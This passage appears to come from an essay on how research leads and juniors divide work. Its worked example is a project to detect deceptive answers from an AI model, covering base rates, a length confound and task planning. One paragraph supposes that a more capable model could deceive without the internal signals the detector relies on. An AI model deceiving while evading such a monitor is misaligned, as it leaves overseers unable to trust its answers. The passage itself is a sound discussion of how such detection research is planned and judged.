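Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers are deceptive. The detector flags 180 of them (90%) and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 honest answers (5%). The juniors have labeled the answers and run the code correctly, so tasks 3 and 4 are finished.

In task 5, a junior then finds that a simple program that looks only at answer length does almost as well as the detector. The deceptive answers were usually longer, so the detector may have learned to recognize long answers. Nobody made a mistake in the labeling or the code, but the team has to create new situations and do both tasks again. If the lead sees this result the same day, the team loses little time. Shibayama and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why basic laboratories had more citations when their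 heads took part in experiments and analysis.

Suppose the team fixes the problem and gets the same error rates. The detector's 90% detection rate meets the specification for task 4, but the lead still has to decide whether the detector is useful. If only one in 1,000 answers is deceptive in ordinary use, 100,000 answers will include 100 deceptive ones. The detector will catch 90 of them, but it will also flag 4,995 honest answers, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct. That might be acceptable if another program can easily check every warning, but not if people have to read them all.

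The model's answers may also be a poor guide to future systems. A more capable model might learn to deceive without producing the internal activity that the detector picks up. The team can test some versions of this in task 5, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The lead has to reach conclusions about such models by argument, because another 1,000 labels wouldn't settle the question.

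Although juniors could finish only two of the six tasks alone, those tasks might take much of the project's time. At three minutes per answer, two people would spend 100 hours on the labeling. But AI agents are also most likely to succeed at tasks with clear tests, so a junior who did only tasks 3 and 4 could soon have little left to do. The lead could ask the junior to draft tasks 1 and 6 as well, then compare the drafts with the lead's own. That would take more of the lead's time on this project, but it would give the junior practice at the parts that are hardest to specify.
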